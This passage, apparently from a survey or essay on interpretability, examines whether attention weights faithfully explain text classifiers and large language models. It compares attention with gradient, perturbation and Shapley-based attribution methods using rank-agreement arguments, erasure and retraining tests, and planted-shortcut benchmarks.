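The missing factor made little practical difference in Bilal and colleagues' tests. With a budget of 128 tokens on Mistral-7B, scoring tokens by their importance while the model answers, instead of while it reads the prompt, raised the average score on a long-document benchmark from 35.87 to 39.81. Scoring by deletion effects brought only minor gains. Attention may therefore be good enough for choosing which tokens to keep, which is less demanding than ranking every word in a sentence.

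Attention weights can also help predict the effects of removing parts of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to do this from attention weights, and finds it competitive with a method that removes parts of every example and takes much more computation. Unlike a raw heatmap, the trained model learns how to use the weights. The paper still calls attention an "imperfect proxy", because the weights miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives a related explanation for why attention is predictive but incomplete. The attention weight controls one main path from a token to the output, but the token can also act through keys and queries.

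### Attention and the Shapley value

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) conclude that, outside degenerate cases, neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values, whatever players and payoff define the game. If they were Shapley values, they would have the Shapley value's theoretical guarantees.

For attention weights, they argue as follows:

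1. Shapley values always add up to the total payoff, so the payoff must be the sum of the attention weights.
2. The weights that a player gives out sum to 1, so every player that pays attention adds 1 to any group it joins. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.
3. Its attention score is the amount of attention it receives, which differs between players. The two cannot be equal for all of them.

They point out that leave-one-out measures a token's contribution only in the orders of arrival where the token comes last. They conclude that if the token also contributes in other orders, its leave-one-out score must differ from its Shapley value.

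Both claims are too strong. In a linear model, leave-one-out scores are the Shapley values. The argument about attention also assumes that a group's payoff is the attention its members give out. If the payoff is instead the attention they receive, each token adds exactly its own weight to any group, so the attention weights are the Shapley values. Any list of scores can be made into Shapley values in the same way, by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores.

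Attention weights and leave-one-out scores are generally not the Shapley values of the game whose payoff is the model's output, which is the game that matters for explaining a prediction. In the three-word review, with a logit of 0 for an empty text, those Shapley values are 0.78 for "warm", 2.26 for "superb" and −1.93 for "dull". They differ from both the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores, and the value for "warm" is again the smallest in magnitude.

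Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout, gives Shapley values. In their game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its tokens. They calculate the maximum flow once, for the whole network, so blocking one token removes only that token's flow. Each token's flow is therefore its Shapley value.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in one layer can compete for capacity further along. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. The credit for each token depends on how one calculates the flow:

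| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole network | 0.50 | 0 (one possible result) |
| Again for every group of tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separately for each token, then added | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Metzger and colleagues choose the separate calculation and acknowledge that its link to the Shapley value is trivial. Every row contains Shapley values for some game, so we can't tell from the label which row describes the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) likewise treats the choice of payoff as the critical question for Shapley explanations.

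Using flow as the payoff also limits what a reader can infer from a score of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted all of the token's information about the label. But a Shapley value of zero guarantees only that the token adds nothing to the flow, which is not a measure of information about the label.

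They acknowledge that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. The claim about confidence is doubtful. In the three-word model, doubling $\theta$ doubles the logit and makes the model more confident, and reversing the sign of $\theta$ reverses its prediction. Neither change affects the attention weights, so the attention flow stays the same.

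## What follows about attention if the other methods disagree too?

In DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other attribution methods about as well as they agree with one another, so it is not the outlier it was in the 2019 control. Researchers have defended four views of what such correlations mean for attention.

Jain and Wallace argue that attention is at fault because it is the outlier. They say that gradients and removal effects have "face validity", meaning that both appear to measure importance, and conclude that anyone who relies on attention should worry that it matches both poorly.

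Neely and colleagues reject the test because it assumes that better methods produce rankings closer to some unobserved ideal, and they doubt that a single ideal exists. A ranking may capture only "a narrow slice of the model's behavior", so many rankings could be equally faithful. If the test were valid, at most one of the methods they compared would be near the ideal for DistilBERT.

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model has exactly one importance ranking for each decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful, and perhaps all are. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest that methods may produce "differently false explanations" of complex models.

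In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) consider attention unnecessary as an explanation. People who use it this way usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and other methods are designed to identify those words.

### What low agreement proves

The share of word pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is called the normalised Kendall distance. Without ties, it equals $(1 - \tau)/2$. As *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) notes, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between rankings $A$ and $B$ is never more than the distance from $A$ to a third ranking $R$ plus the distance from $R$ to $B$:

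$$\frac{1 - \tau(A,B)}{2} \le \frac{1 - \tau(A,R)}{2} + \frac{1 - \tau(R,B)}{2}$$

Rearranging gives the limit that applied earlier to Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP:

$$\tau(A,R) + \tau(B,R) \le 1 + \tau(A,B)$$

If two methods have a tau of $t$ with each other, at least one of them has a tau of at most $(1 + t)/2$ with any reference ranking. For $t = 0.2$, the limit is 0.6, so at least one method orders 20% or more of the word pairs differently from the reference.

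The four-word review "the film felt dull" illustrates what the limit does not settle. Attention ranked the words *dull, felt, film, the*, and leave-one-out ranked them *dull, film, the, felt*. The tau between the two rankings was 0.33. The table compares both rankings with four possible reference rankings.

| Reference ranking | Tau with attention | Tau with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| dull, film, felt, the | 0.67 | 0.67 |
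| dull, felt, film, the | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| dull, film, the, felt | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| the, felt, film, dull | −0.67 | −0.67 |

When two methods have low agreement, both can be fairly accurate, either one can be perfect, or both can give nearly the reverse of the correct ranking. Low agreement limits how accurate the two can be together, but it doesn't show which is worse. The limit applies only if a correct ranking exists.

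By the same reasoning, the mean tau between a group of methods and any reference is at most $(1 + \bar{t})/2$, where $\bar{t}$ is the mean tau over all pairs in the group. For attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues' published values give a limit of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the dataset. Their claim that at most one method could be near the ideal also holds if "near" means a tau above 0.8. Two such methods would need a tau above 0.6 with each other, but the highest value for any pair on DistilBERT is 0.595.

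Jukić and colleagues admit that judging methods by agreement assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they say they can't verify. The limits above partly refute this assumption for their own DistilBERT models. The mean tau over all pairs was 0.15 to 0.18, so the four methods can have an average tau of at most 0.59 with any single correct ranking. With Pearson's $r$, which they prefer, the limit for four methods is $\sqrt{(1 + 3\bar{r})/4}$, or about 0.72 at best. Either "close" is a loose standard, or most of the methods aren't close to one true set of scores.

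### When the outlier argument works

The triangle inequality applies equally to all methods, so it can't show that the outlier is the inaccurate one without a further assumption about how methods err.

Suppose that one correct ranking $R$ exists, and that each method orders any given pair of words correctly with a fixed probability, independently of the other methods. Two methods then agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

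$$\tau(A,B) = \tau(A,R)\,\tau(B,R)$$

With three methods that correlate positively with $R$, this can be solved for each one:

$$\tau(A,R) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau(A,B)\,\tau(A,C)}{\tau(B,C)}}$$

In the 2019 test, attention had an average tau of about 0.3 with both gradients and leave-one-out, while gradients and leave-one-out had a tau of roughly 0.55 with each other. The formula gives 0.40 for attention and 0.74 for each of the other two. Under these assumptions, Jain and Wallace's inference is sound. It also doesn't require a nearly perfect method as the standard, although Chaszczewicz, summarising Neely and colleagues, describes the agreement test as assuming one.

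The inference requires independent errors. Suppose instead that all three methods have a tau of 0.55 with the correct ranking, and that gradients and leave-one-out make half of their mistakes on the same word pairs, compared with about 23% by chance. The three correlations are the same as before, but attention is as accurate as the other two methods. Gradients and leave-one-out probably do share some errors, since both missed "dull" and "lifeless" in the toy model.

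A wider set of methods makes the argument easier to check. With four methods, the formula gives three estimates for each, one for every pair of partners, and these should match if the assumptions hold. Neely and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their published correlations for IMDb give the following ranges for each method's tau with a single correct ranking:

| Model | Attention | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
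|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.26–0.29 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.81–0.91 |
| DistilBERT | 0.47–0.67 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.32–0.46 | 0.31–0.45 |

The BiLSTM supports the outlier argument well. The three estimates for attention are nearly equal and far below those for every other method. LIME removes words while Integrated Gradients follows gradients, so their agreement is hard to explain by a shared procedure. The result is limited to the BiLSTM that Neely and colleagues trained, since Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed much less in the one that Jukić and colleagues trained.

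By the same calculation, attention rollout is the most accurate of the four methods for DistilBERT. Someone who uses the argument against attention in the BiLSTM has to accept this result too, or explain why the assumptions fail for DistilBERT.

The wide spread of the estimates for attention suggests that these assumptions fail. With correlations this weak, even a small shared bias has a large effect. If the tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT were 0.10 higher, for instance because both favoured the same punctuation, the estimate for attention based on those two methods would fall from 0.47 to 0.33. In the BiLSTM, the same change would lower it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

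The disagreement among the other methods removes one argument against attention but doesn't provide one in its favour, and all four methods may be poor guides to DistilBERT. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) add that attention shouldn't be trusted more just because it is part of the model, since "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation.

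### Related methods count as one

Related methods are likely to share errors as well as code, which is why Neely and colleagues leave such pairs out of their averages. Putting them back in can turn almost any method into an outlier, as these groups of three show for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Method being judged | Compared with | Its tau with each | Their tau with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.45 |
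| LIME | DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 |

DeepLIFT is in the apparent majority in the first three rows and is the outlier in the last. Deep-SHAP adds no evidence where it correlates perfectly with DeepLIFT, as in Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM.

Agreement between unrelated methods is stronger evidence because they share fewer sources of error, but they can still share some. LIME and leave-one-out both create unnatural sentences, and Bastings and Filippova warn that a model's confidence may drop because the altered input is unlike its training data, even if the missing word was unimportant. Neely and colleagues also cite Camburu and colleagues (2019), who found that both LIME and SHAP tended to rank a token with zero contribution first, so the two methods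 could agree on such a token and both be wrong.

### Does one prediction have one correct ranking?

Jukić and colleagues are right that a trained network gives one fixed output for every input, including every altered version of a sentence. But those outputs alone don't determine a ranking of the words. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked "dull", "lifeless" and "slow" in opposite orders, and neither was unfaithful.

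The argument from disagreement works once someone chooses a question. If the question is how much the output changes when one word is deleted, leave-one-out gives the answer by definition. Any method that ranks the words differently is wrong about the effect of deletion, though it may still be right about something else.

Jukić and colleagues found that methods agreed less on examples the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones, which makes a single ranking less likely. They suggest that easy examples contain a lot of evidence for the same label. They compare this to the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for cases where many descriptions fit equally well, but insist that it concerns only plausibility, since one model should have one faithful explanation. Yet a text with a lot of evidence for one label is like the review with both "dull" and "lifeless", where even exact methods disagree.

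Jacovi and Goldberg help to locate the missing assumption. They identify three that underlie existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

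Linearity is the assumption closest to what the agreement test requires. Where it holds, as in a linear model, there is a single ranking by contribution. The BiLSTM sentiment classifiers may be closer to linear than DistilBERT is.

Even the model assumption can be disputed. DeepLIFT gave different scores to two ways of writing the same three-word network. The two versions always produce the same output, so DeepLIFT is unfaithful under this assumption. But someone who wants an explanation to reflect the intermediate steps could reject the assumption, arguing that the two versions reach that output through different reasoning.

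Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it must misdescribe the model on some inputs, which a determined critic will find. Under an all-or-nothing standard, we can therefore be almost certain that at least one method is unfaithful without comparing any. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A method could be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

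### Several right answers do not make every answer right

Some rankings are wrong even if, as Neely and colleagues suspect, there is no single ideal ranking. Suppose the review with "dull", "lifeless" and "slow" also contains the word "the", which the model ignores completely. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree about the other three words, but both rank "slow" above "the". A ranking with "the" at the top would be wrong about both the effect of deleting each word and each word's share of the output.

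Wiegreffe and Pinter are less permissive than they are sometimes read to be. They describe attention as providing an explanation, "not *the* explanation", and argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. But they make that argument about explanations that only have to be plausible. For the stricter aim of understanding how the model links inputs to outputs, they accept that being able to produce very different attention weights for the same prediction would count against attention.

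Jain and Wallace also accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They think attention should then highlight all of them, though they concede that others may settle for weights that show one sufficient reason. In the review, a heatmap that highlights just "dull" would meet only the weaker standard.

A defender of attention therefore has to specify what the weights explain. The weights correctly describe one step of the computation, but readers of a heatmap usually want to know how the words affected the prediction.

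Neely and colleagues don't treat all explanations as equally good either. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests in place of agreement, and in 2022 they also recommended having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. Such checks can't establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Neely and colleagues also planned to construct artificial data with a single correct ranking, which suggests that their doubts about whether such a ranking exists mainly concern ordinary text.

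Their objection is strongest for DistilBERT and weaker for the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks, where unrelated methods do agree.

### Is attention needed at all?

Bastings and Filippova's argument doesn't depend on any correlation. They assume the user is a model developer, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. Most attribution methods take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights reflect only one point in it.

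They also reject convenience as a reason for using attention. Attention needs only a forward pass, but a gradient adds just one backward pass and a single line of code. Leave-one-out takes more computation, with $n + 1$ forward passes for $n$ words, and they leave out LIME because of how much computation it requires.

They find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. The agreement test needs gradients that are reliable enough to judge attention, but such gradients would also be reliable enough to explain the prediction. If the gradients are unreliable, a weak correlation with them is little evidence about attention.

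The argument is weak because a method can fail at its purpose. Bastings and Filippova endorse no specific method, so a developer who follows their advice on DistilBERT still has to choose between rankings that barely correlate. They help somewhat by separating sensitivity, which the plain gradient measures, from saliency, a word's actual effect on the prediction, which they assign to gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But those two methods gave different scores to "dull" and "lifeless", so a developer who wants to measure saliency still has to choose between them.

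Their evidence from outside text classification is also limited. They cite Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), who found that saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention in machine translation, the task for which researchers first visualised attention. If "better" means closer to human alignments, the result concerns plausibility under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human-provided answers.

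Bastings and Filippova limit their conclusion to developers who want to know which words mattered. Attention may suit other users, and they mention an experiment in which people finished a task faster with attention trained under supervision than with random or ordinary attention. They also consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research topic. Their argument gives a developer good reason to start with another method, but it doesn't establish how badly attention misranks the words in any particular model.

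## Can tests that use no other method as the standard show which explanation is right?

Erasure tests check an explanation against the model's own behaviour. If a method ranks "dull" as the most important word in a negative review, removing "dull" should lower the probability of "negative", and keeping only "dull" should leave it high. Because these tests don't use another method's ranking as the standard, they might show how badly attention misranks the words, which correlations between rankings could not.

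DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) included both checks in *ERASER*, a benchmark that Sarpong and Commey describe as the standard evaluation for text classification. Let $r$ be the $k$ words that a method ranks highest, and $F$ the probability of the class predicted from the full text:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the words an explanation ranks highest are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so lower is better.

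The scores depend on $k$, as the review with "dull", "lifeless" and "slow" shows. Either "dull" or "lifeless" alone adds 0.9 to the model's output, including both adds nothing more, and "slow" adds 0.1. Leave-one-out ranks "slow" first, while the Shapley value ranks it last.

| Measure | Leave-one-out ranking | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.10 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.10 | 0.90 |
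| Sufficiency, top word | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency, top two words | 0 | 0.10 |

Each ranking scores best twice. DeYoung and colleagues average over several values of $k$, which reduces the influence of any single cut-off, but someone still has to choose the values.

### Attention in large language models

Attention does surprisingly well in some recent erasure tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared three attention scores and three gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test, the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens were replaced with zeros. In the other, those of all the other tokens were. Both tests measured the probability of the correct next token. The total below is the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first, so higher is better. Known 1000 consists of factual statements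 to complete, and SQuAD of questions about a passage.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

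Mean attention beats every gradient method on all three tasks, although its lead over Integrated Gradients on IMDb is tiny. Rollout does much worse and falls below random scores on Known 1000, perhaps because of its bias towards early tokens in causal models. Jantsch and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour attention or gradients, since both were baselines for their own method, which had the highest total on every task.

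*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite on the same factual statements. It tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and reported the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and a random baseline's, so 0 means no better than random. On Llama3-8B, last-layer attention scored −0.01 and rollout −0.26, compared with 0.38 for Integrated Gradients and 0.59 for input times gradient. Averaged over the six models, both attention methods scored slightly below 0 and every other method scored above it.

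The models are closely related and the dataset is the same, so the difference most likely comes from the tests. Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens in order of rank. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used a "soft" test, which keeps or blanks each token at random, with a probability that depends on the token's score. Soft sufficiency keeps high-scoring tokens more often, while soft comprehensiveness blanks them more often. A higher result is better on both measures.

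Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the soft test. If a token's score $s_t$ is its chance of being kept, a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those numbers. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 2.4 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power $a$, chosen so that every method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $n$ tokens:

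$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t^{\,a} = \pi$$

They then average the results over many values of $\pi$. In the example, both methods now get the same score.

In the original soft sufficiency test on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept only 17. Random scores reached 0.132, higher than the score of any established method, while attention had the second-lowest score at 0.052. After the correction, attention had the highest score of all nine methods and random scores had the lowest.

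The flaw may have lowered attention's score in *Noiser* too, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the gradient methods kept only slightly more words than attention in Huang and Chan's test. Another possible cause is that language models often put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In a test that uses only the ranking, that token takes up just one place, but in a soft test, its very large weight can leave all the other tokens with almost no chance of being kept.

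### Attention's place depends on the task

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add tokens in order of importance and record how often the predicted label differs from the original. They repeated the soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that the model couldn't shift attention to other tokens after losing one.

The table shows where last-layer attention ranks among seven methods, calculated from their results for Llama-3.1-8B (before the slash) and Mistral-7B (after it). The other six are the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, ReAGent (which replaces tokens with another model's suggestions) and Value Zeroing (which blanks a token's value vectors). The ranking excludes random scores and Huang and Chan's own method. BoolQ is the set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

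| Test | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 6 / 5 |
| Insertion | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| Soft sufficiency | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 3 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 1 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Soft sufficiency, frozen attention | 1 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, frozen attention | 1 / 4 | 5 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

In every test on Llama, attention ranks first or second on IMDb film reviews and fifth or lower on BoolQ. Whether attention appears to be among the most faithful methods therefore depends on which dataset a researcher uses.

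Long passages alone can't explain the weak results on BoolQ, because attention did well on SQuAD. The type of answer may matter. SQuAD answers are usually phrases in the passage, so a model can attend to the phrase and copy it, while answering "true" or "false" requires comparing the passage with the question. Neither paper tested this.

Attention's rank on Mistral also varies with the test, but its sixth place in soft comprehensiveness on SST-2 is weak evidence of how faithful it is, because random scores beat all seven methods on that test with both models. The differences between ranks can also be small. On IMDb with Llama, the first-place method scores 0.603 in soft sufficiency and the last-place method scores 0.559.

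Huang and Chan also ran the two soft tests on Llama-3.1-70B. Averaged over five datasets, attention had the highest soft sufficiency, at 0.619. It ranked second in soft comprehensiveness, at 0.416, behind their new method, which combines attention with gradients. They still say that attention alone is lacking as an attribution method, because several methods consistently beat it in their tests with frozen weights. The table supports this for BoolQ but not for IMDb on Llama.

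### Erasing attention weights

These results differ from those of the best-known erasure test of attention, which Serrano and Smith (2019) ran on recurrent and convolutional text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They removed attention weights instead of words, setting selected weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and leaving the hidden states unchanged. They then counted how many weights they had to remove before the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this number should be small. They compared removing weights in random order, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient.

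According to Chaszczewicz's summary, removing positions with high gradients changed the decision more easily than removing positions with high attention. The three-word review from the earlier comparison with removal effects shows how this can happen. "Warm", "superb" and "dull" have attention weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If their contents are 1, 3 and −7, the logit is 0.8 and the prediction is positive. Removing "warm", the word with the most attention, lowers the logit to 0.5. Removing "superb", which has the largest product of weight and content, lowers it to −0.14 and makes the prediction negative.

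This test should have favoured attention, because it removes exactly what the weights multiply and avoids the encoder's mixing of words. Attention's failure here is therefore stronger evidence than its weak correlation with word importance that the weights lack information about content. But how quickly a decision changes depends mostly on the first few removals, so the test shows little about the rest of the ranking.

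### Five properties instead of one

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured several properties at once. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, on film reviews and on tweets labelled by sentiment. They tested the plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals at ReLU steps), occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME. Attention was not included. The five properties were:

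- **Agreement with human rationales:** whether the top-ranked words are those that annotators marked as justifying the label.
- **Confidence indication:** how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- **Faithfulness:** how quickly performance falls when the most important words are masked first.
- **Rationale consistency:** whether two models with similar internal activations on a text get similar explanations.
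- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that cause similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

Gradient-based methods had the best or second-best average over these properties for every combination of model and task. On BERT, for example, input times gradient averaged 0.796 on e-SNLI and 0.754 on the tweets, compared with 0.523 and 0.556 for occlusion. LIME had the best average in two of the nine combinations.

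These averages mix very different properties, so the faithfulness results are more useful here. Atanasova and colleagues masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words and computed the area under the performance curve, where lower is better. The table gives the results for BERT. A gradient method produces one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, and "length" and "mean" are two ways to combine those numbers into one score.

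| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Plain gradient, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input times gradient, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

How the numbers are combined matters more than which of the two gradient methods is used. Input times gradient is the best method in the table on e-SNLI and the tweets when it uses the vector's length, but it is only about as good as random when it uses the mean. Atanasova and colleagues attribute the weaker result to averaging away the differences between words. The conclusion that gradient-based methods work best therefore holds only for some versions of them.

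On the film reviews, no method clearly beats random scores for BERT. These texts average 835 words, so they probably repeat a lot of evidence, and masking one negative word leaves many others. Occlusion also does poorly on the shorter texts, even though it works by removing words. Like leave-one-out, it measures the effect of each word alone, while the test removes words cumulatively. The Shapley result on e-SNLI may be a copying error, because it matches the random baseline exactly, including the standard deviation.

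### Planting the right answer

Another approach is to train a model to rely on words that researchers choose. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) added artificial tokens to training texts so that the tokens revealed the label. In the simplest version, a single token indicated the label. In others, the token indicated the label only when a second token was present, or the order of two tokens determined the label. After checking that the trained LSTM or BERT model followed the shortcut, they tested whether each attribution method ranked the added tokens highest.

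Some popular methods did badly even on the simplest shortcut, depending on their settings. The length of the plain gradient, which many researchers consider too simple, worked very well for BERT. This agrees with Atanasova and colleagues' results, although the two tests have little in common. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention.

A planted shortcut partly avoids the objection that a prediction has no single correct ranking, because the test only checks whether the planted tokens rank above the rest. When two planted tokens work together, either may come first.

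The main weakness is that real texts rarely contain a single decisive token. Chaszczewicz notes that results on data with a known answer may not carry over to the data a user cares about. A method that finds one decisive token may still do poorly when sentiment is spread over a paragraph.

For large language models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) measures whether attribution scores pick out the relevant tokens in a curated set of texts that contain distracting material. Gradient- and attention-based methods got negative values on this measure. This is weaker evidence than a test with a trained shortcut, because the model may not rely on the words that ought to decide the answer.

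### The direction of influence

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check whether the most important word supports the prediction or opposes it. Let $w_t$ be the score of the word that a method ranks highest. The explanation fails if the score and the effect of removal have opposite signs:

$$w_t\,\big[F(x) - F(x_{-t})\big] < 0$$

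Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever the word with the highest weight counts against the prediction. This happened in the original three-word review, where deleting "warm" raised the logit.

The methods Liu and colleagues tested included raw attention and methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance propagation. Most of the methods often failed, and raw attention did especially badly.

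This matters to a user who assumes that a highlighted word supports the verdict. It would not affect someone who reads the weights only as the strength of a word's influence, because that reading makes no claim about direction. The test also uses leave-one-out to determine direction, so it still treats another attribution method as the standard, though only for direction.

### Inputs the model has never seen

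Erasure tests create unnatural inputs, as do the perturbation methods they are used to judge. A method can score well by highlighting tokens whose removal breaks the sentence, even if those tokens mattered little to the original prediction.

Chat models can also fail to answer in the required format. Huang and Chan found that Llama might do this unless they added the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On IMDb and SQuAD, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the review or passage, to avoid cutting off the sentence just before the answer. Soft tests, which only partly blank the inputs, were meant to reduce the problem, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that these inputs may still differ from natural text.

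Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining as a solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Score every input in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the highest-scoring features from all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal.

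The new model is trained on the altered inputs, so any extra loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. On image datasets, many popular methods did no better than random removal. The comparison did not include attention.

Retraining causes a different problem when words are redundant. Suppose a method correctly ranks "dull" first and ROAR removes it everywhere. The retrained model can learn to use "lifeless" instead, so accuracy barely falls and the method looks unfaithful, even though the original model did use "dull".

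Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by masking a few tokens, retraining, recomputing the scores on the new model, and repeating. Once the new model relies on "lifeless", they can find and mask that word too in the next round. They tested four measures, including attention for the BiLSTM, on eight datasets with BiLSTM and RoBERTa models. The most faithful measure depended on both the model and the task, much as attention's ranking depended on the task in Huang and Chan's results.

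The retrained model is still a different model from the one that needs explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) avoids this problem by masking random tokens while fine-tuning the original model. The model learns to handle gaps in the text, so it can be used for both the prediction and the test. Attribution methods that use masking became consistently more faithful in these models. Their poor performance elsewhere may therefore come partly from models that were never trained on masked text.

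*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. An explanation is faithful for a given kind of intervention if its scores predict the observed effects within a set tolerance, and if the intervention is valid. For masking, validity means that the model was trained on masked contexts. The paper's claim that gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second is too general. A perturbation method meets the second condition on a model trained with masks, and gradients predict every effect of removal exactly in a linear model.

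Masked training can't help someone who has to explain an existing model without changing it. Developers of large commercial models can therefore use it, but outside researchers rarely can.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found that different faithfulness metrics rank explanations differently. They proposed judging the metrics by diagnosticity, the probability that a metric scores a relatively faithful explanation above a randomly generated one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics and needed fewer runs of the model.

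However, beating random scores is a low standard. A metric can distinguish LIME from random scores almost every time and still not show whether LIME or attention is better.

Huang and Chan's results can be used to measure how much the tests disagree for large language models. Each test ranks the same seven methods, so Kendall's tau can compare the tests' rankings, just as earlier studies used it to compare explanations. The values below, calculated from their published scores, are for Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and Mistral-7B after it.

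| Pair of tests | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 1.00 |
| Insertion, soft sufficiency | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.81 / −0.67 |
| Deletion, soft comprehensiveness | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.10 / −0.19 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
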